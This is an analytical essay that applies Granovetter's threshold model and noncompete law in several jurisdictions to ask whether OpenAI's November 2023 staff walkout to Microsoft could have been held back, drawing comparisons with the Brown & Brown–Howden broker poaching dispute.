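Shares could also keep her from leaving her job in California. If she had $1.6 million in unvested shares and her new employer did not replace them, leaving her San Francisco job would cost her $1.61 million. That is more than the French researcher loses when her new employer replaces her shares. On these numbers, Microsoft's plan to match equity mattered at least as much as the difference between Californian and French law.

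She could also ignore the noncompete. In China, she would owe $600,000 in damages at the ministry's suggested ceiling, so a 50% chance of paying has an expected cost of $300,000. That is far less than the $1.39 million she loses by obeying, although a court might also order her to stop work. This may partly explain why Zhou Chang could start at ByteDance before Alibaba began arbitration. Ignoring the clause is less attractive in England, where a judge can grant an injunction within weeks, and least attractive in Florida, where a judge generally must grant one.

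### From one researcher to 770

Whether she leaves also depends on her colleagues. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter defines a person's *threshold* as the share of the group that must act before the benefits of acting outweigh the drawbacks for her, so that she acts too. Strikes are one of his examples. Being one of only a few strikers is risky, so a teacher without tenure will probably wait for more colleagues to commit than a teacher with tenure would.

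If r(t) is the share of the group that has acted by round t, then the share in the next round is

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

where F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. The process stops when a round brings in nobody new.

Suppose the thresholds of OpenAI's 770 employees follow a bell curve with an average of 25 percent and a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. About two-thirds of the staff then have thresholds between 10 and 40 percent, and about 5 percent have thresholds of zero or below and will leave whatever anyone else does. Suppose also that every extra $100,000 in exit costs raises everyone's threshold by one percentage point, or about eight colleagues. Nobody has measured the distribution of thresholds or the effect of exit costs on them at an AI lab.

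If all 770 employees were in the same position as the researcher in the table, leaving would cost each of them $450,000 more in England than in California. That would raise the average threshold from 25 to 29.5 percent.

| Round | Total who have left, California | Total who have left, England |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 19 |
| 2 | 68 | 28 |
| 3 | 109 | 32 |
| 4 | 180 | 35 |
| 5 | 353 | 37 |
| 6 | 707 | 39 |
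| Final | 770 | 42 |

In California, 37 people, or 4.8 percent of the staff, leave first. Everyone with a threshold of 4.8 percent or lower then follows, which raises the total to 68, or 8.9 percent. That share prompts more people to leave, bringing the total to 109. By the fifth round, nearly half the staff have left, and almost everyone else follows.

In England only 19 people leave first. They persuade nine more, who persuade four or five more, and the walkout ends after 42 people have left. The average employee needs only about 35 more colleagues to leave before they will than in California, but 728 fewer people leave.

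The tipping point is an average threshold of about 29 percent, or roughly $410,000 in extra cost per person, so a small change in cost could reverse the English result. If the lab also paid salaries during the noncompete, as Google reportedly does for some DeepMind staff, leaving would cost each person $100,000 less. The average threshold would fall to 28.5 percent and all 770 would eventually leave. That would take 19 rounds instead of seven, so even a cost too small to stop a walkout can give a board time to negotiate.

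How much people's thresholds vary can matter as much as the average. In one of Granovetter's examples, 100 people have an average threshold of 25. If the standard deviation is just below 12.2, about six people act, and just above it nearly everyone does. In a company of 770 employees, the same proportions would mean about 46 people or almost the whole company. If the members of a group are too alike, there may be nobody willing to go first.

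He also warned against inferring what individuals want from what the group does. OpenAI's 747 signatures could have come from 747 people loyal to Altman, or from a few loyal people and hundreds who followed. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* repeats a Business Insider report in which one employee said Altman was "not the best CEO" but millions of dollars in equity were at stake. Employees also told Business Insider that Microsoft was slow and bureaucratic. People like this would readily sign a letter but would move only after many colleagues had.

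A real walkout probably wouldn't have such a sharp tipping point. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior makes the outcome of a threshold model less sensitive to small changes. In an AI lab, a few people might resign on impulse and lead colleagues to follow who would otherwise have waited. People also give more weight to what their friends do. Granovetter describes a person who will join a crowd of 100 once half of it has acted. So far 48 people have, including 15 of her 20 friends. If she counts friends double, she sees 52.5 percent participation and joins too.

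### Promises and money from Microsoft

In Granovetter's model, people respond to colleagues who have already acted. OpenAI's employees could respond to a promise instead, because the letter showed them how many others said they would leave. If they believed it, they would not have to wait for others to leave first.

In the English example, the walkout stops at 42 if people respond only to actual resignations, but all 770 leave if they confidently expect at least 89 colleagues to go. In the French and Chinese examples, they must expect about 240 to go. In Florida no number is enough, because even if everyone expected a complete walkout, some would stay, others would notice, and the plan would fail. The letter could therefore have been more important in London or Paris than in San Francisco, where the first 37 departures would have been enough to make the rest follow.

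A rich employer can also make leaving easier by covering the salary and shares that each person loses while waiting, though it can't restore skills that go out of date. The next table shows the results with this coverage, again assuming that people watch only actual resignations.

| | People who leave without help | People who leave with help | Cost of helping all 770 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 770 | 770 | $0 |
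| England | 42 | 770 | $231 million |
| France | 4 | 770 | $821 million |
| China | 4 | 770 | $832 million |
| Florida | 0 | 6 | $3.7 billion |

Microsoft could have afforded any of these sums, since it expected to spend about $25 billion on absorbing OpenAI's staff. On these assumptions, a noncompete in England, France or China would not have stopped people from leaving for Microsoft if Microsoft had been willing to pay for the wait, though it is less clear whether it would have been.

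### What the wait costs Microsoft and the board

Researchers who can start tomorrow are worth more than the same researchers in a year. Suppose OpenAI's team was worth $30 billion to Microsoft if it started immediately, and each month of waiting reduced that value by $900 million. After six months the team would be worth $24.6 billion, slightly less than the $25 billion it would cost to hire. After 12 months it would be worth $19.2 billion. Microsoft would lose money if it had to wait more than about five and a half months, even without paying the researchers while they were idle.

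Microsoft might still have made the offer so that the staff wouldn't join Google or xAI, but a noncompete would have prevented that for a time at no cost to Microsoft.

The board could probably afford to enforce the noncompetes. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion. That spending comes to about $93 million a day, roughly what a French lab in the earlier example would pay to keep 700 people away from competitors for a year.

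It would be much harder for a lab to afford having no researchers. It would still have to pay for much of the computing power it had ordered. If its finances matched OpenAI's in 2025, it would also have to persuade investors to cover a gap of $21 billion a year, and enforcing the noncompetes would not give them a reason to do so.

### November 2023 in four other places

This comparison places OpenAI in each of the other four places, with the same directors, investors and license to Microsoft. It assumes that every employee had signed the strictest contract the local courts would probably enforce. The directors could still have dismissed Altman on Friday, and Brockman and Pachocki could still have resigned that night. In San Francisco, they resigned without an offer from Microsoft.

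In London, the plan's first obstacle would have been the start date. Altman might have been free to join Microsoft on Monday if the board had dismissed him without the notice it owed him. But employees who resigned that day with three months' notice would have worked for OpenAI until February 20, 2024, and their noncompetes would have kept them from joining Microsoft until May 20. They could still have signed the letter. Microsoft would have had to tell them to work out their notice, because encouraging them to leave early might have made it liable for their breach of contract, as BGC was in the brokers' case.

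The London board could also have asked people to keep working during those three months instead of sending them home. No court would have forced them to work, but anyone who refused might have lost their pay. Emmett Shear, the new chief executive, would have had until February to win people over, rather than two days. The revolt would have continued, but as a slow negotiation.

In Paris, too, the start date would have been the first part of the plan to fail, and the wait would have been longer. With three months' notice and a 12-month noncompete, staff could not have joined Microsoft until February 2025. The board would have had to decide which staff to pay to honor their noncompetes and which to release from them. If it had released most of the engineers and held only the senior researchers to theirs, Microsoft could have hired a large but incomplete team in the spring of 2024.

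In Hangzhou, the offer to hire everybody would have partly worked. Employees could have left after 30 days, and those without access to secrets could have joined Microsoft at once. The offer would have been weakest for the senior researchers, who would have had to either wait a year or risk damages and an order to stop work. Chinese companies have hired people in this position anyway, so a determined employer might have taken the whole team and dealt with the claims later.

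If the walkout had happened in Miami under the law Florida passed in 2025, Microsoft's announcement on Sunday night would have been the first step to fail. The board could have asked a judge to bar Microsoft from hiring anyone who had signed a noncompete, though it would have had to be willing to sue the company that funded it. The staff could have had to wait until November 2027 to join Microsoft, whose lawyers would probably have advised Nadella not to promise jobs to everyone.

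Vanham and Gordon's statement that noncompetes stop people from taking their knowledge elsewhere "at a moment's notice" describes the difference more accurately than their prediction that a revolt abroad would have no chance. Staff in all four places could have refused to work for the board, but, except partly in China, they could not have promised to be at work for Microsoft within days.

### Could any court hold back 700 people?

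The opposite view is that the board would have lost anywhere, because no judge can force 700 people to keep working. In November 2023, a commentator in Startup Daily questioned whether noncompetes "would have made any difference" to the outcome. He also expected OpenAI's shareholder agreement to have included a provision to stop Microsoft from poaching its staff.

A recent dispute between insurance brokers is a useful test case. On December 18, 2025, about 200 employees in four offices of the American broker Brown & Brown began resigning without notice to join a competitor, Howden US, the next day. Agency Checklists' *Howden's Holiday Poaching of 200+ Employees Ends in Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Brown & Brown sued in Massachusetts on December 22, alleging that local managers had planned the move for months over Signal and called themselves "Seal Team Six". On December 29 the court issued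 a temporary order with the defendants' consent.

The contracts barred people from using confidential information, recruiting colleagues, and serving their old clients for two years, but did not contain full noncompetes. The temporary order enforced similar limits but let Howden keep any client that had formally switched by 5 p.m. that day.

According to Hemenway (2026), in *Judge Says Howden US Must Stop Soliciting Brown & Brown Employees*, a judge issued a broader order on November 23, 2026, directed at all 273 former employees. It bars Howden from recruiting more of Brown & Brown's staff for a year and from serving clients the former employees had worked with. Hemenway does not mention any term that requires them to return to Brown & Brown or give up their new jobs.

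A court can bind hundreds of people with one order, but this one came about 11 months after the first resignations. The order that came within 11 days covered Howden and the 28 former employees Brown & Brown had sued. Neither order made the employees return to Brown & Brown. By the spring, Howden had taken customers worth about $31 million a year, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. A Minnesota judge restrained 16 of the former employees but let them keep serving clients who had already moved. Brown & Brown has said the dispute could cost it $60 million in 2026, or about $220,000 for each person who left.

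Other brokers have had similar results. A federal judge granted Marsh an injunction against senior staff in its Florida region who had left for Howden, but did not give Marsh everything it wanted on client work (Insurance Journal, *Marsh Awarded Injunction Against Former Employees Now With Howden US*, 2026). *Poaching wars* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Marsh spent $30 million in a single quarter fighting rivals over staff.

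These orders hurt Howden because much of a broker's value lies in her clients, and a judge can bar her from serving them while letting her keep her job. An AI researcher is valuable for the work she does, so a ban on serving old customers would hardly affect her. To have a similar effect, a court would have to keep her out of the job itself, which requires a noncompete.

A ban on recruiting could do more if it came early enough. In the California example, a judge who stopped all further departures after the third round would limit the walkout to 109 people. But Brown & Brown waited 11 days for its first court order, while OpenAI's letter went from 505 signatures to 747 in one day. California also might not enforce such a ban.

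The opposite view is therefore right that the law could not have kept OpenAI's company running, but it is weaker as an explanation of why the directors gave in. Toner's testimony suggests they were less afraid of losing the company than of seeing its staff continue the same work at Microsoft.

Enforceable noncompetes would have made the board's position much stronger. It could have answered the letter by saying that anyone was free to resign, but that nobody would build the next model at Microsoft for six months or a year. A commercial board could hardly make that threat, because carrying it out would destroy its shareholders' money, but a nonprofit board might have meant it. The threat would not have reassured Sutskever, who feared for the company itself.

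### If it happened again

OpenAI now employs thousands of people, which makes it harder to find one company that would hire them all. At the roughly $32 million per person that Microsoft expected to spend in 2023, hiring 4,000 people would cost about $130 billion. A competitor would more likely hire only the few hundred it wanted most, and the others would have no promise of a job.

Without a promise to replace their shares, many employees would stay even in California. If each person lost just one year's shares, worth $800,000 in the example, the average threshold would rise to 33 percent and only about 2 percent of the staff would leave. More would leave if they expected the company to collapse, because the shares they gave up would soon lose their value anyway.

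A large staff may also split. Granovetter imagines a city in which 1 percent of people will riot unprompted, another 1 percent will join once 1 percent have, and so on. A crowd of 100 with exactly this mix would all riot. But if 100 people are drawn at random from the city, there is a 37 percent chance that nobody is willing to start and a 14 percent chance that one person starts and nobody is ready to follow. So more than half of such crowds would produce at most one rioter. If the teams in a big lab mainly watch their own members, some teams might leave almost entirely while others with similar views stay.

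Trade-secret suits would probably do more to slow a repeat of the walkout than to prevent it. If the staff were moving to a company with no license to OpenAI's technology, and each person faced a one in five chance of a suit costing $1 million, that would add $190,000 to each person's cost of leaving. In the model, all 770 people still leave, but it takes ten rounds instead of seven.

The danger is greater for organizers. In the Californian example, the walkout depends on 37 people who would leave even if nobody else had. If the threat of a lawsuit made each of them wait for just one colleague to leave first, the walkout would never begin, even though the other 733 people were as willing to leave as before. A dismissed chief executive could still start it from outside, and a public letter would let people commit to leaving at the same time.

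Where employees went would matter more than it did in 2023. That week, the lawyer Dina Blikshteyn said that OpenAI's Californian staff could take their know-how to Microsoft but not OpenAI's trade secrets (quoted in Haynes Boone's *Blikshteyn on ABC7 Bay Area*, 2023). This restriction mattered less at Microsoft because it had a license. Employees who joined Google, Meta or a new startup would have to be careful not to take trade secrets with them, and OpenAI could search for evidence that they had.

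OpenAI's board would also depend less on Microsoft. OpenAI's *NEXT PHASE OF MICROSOFT PARTNERSHIP* explains that the April 2026 agreement lets OpenAI offer its products through any cloud provider. If Microsoft hired the staff, the directors could look for computers from another provider, but they would still need people who knew how to run the models on them.

Anthropic's staff might not need to threaten a walkout. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing to go public as giving the founders and employees together the power to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its mission. He also describes its core business plan as using AI to improve AI. A board would have to keep fewer researchers as the models became able to do more of that work.
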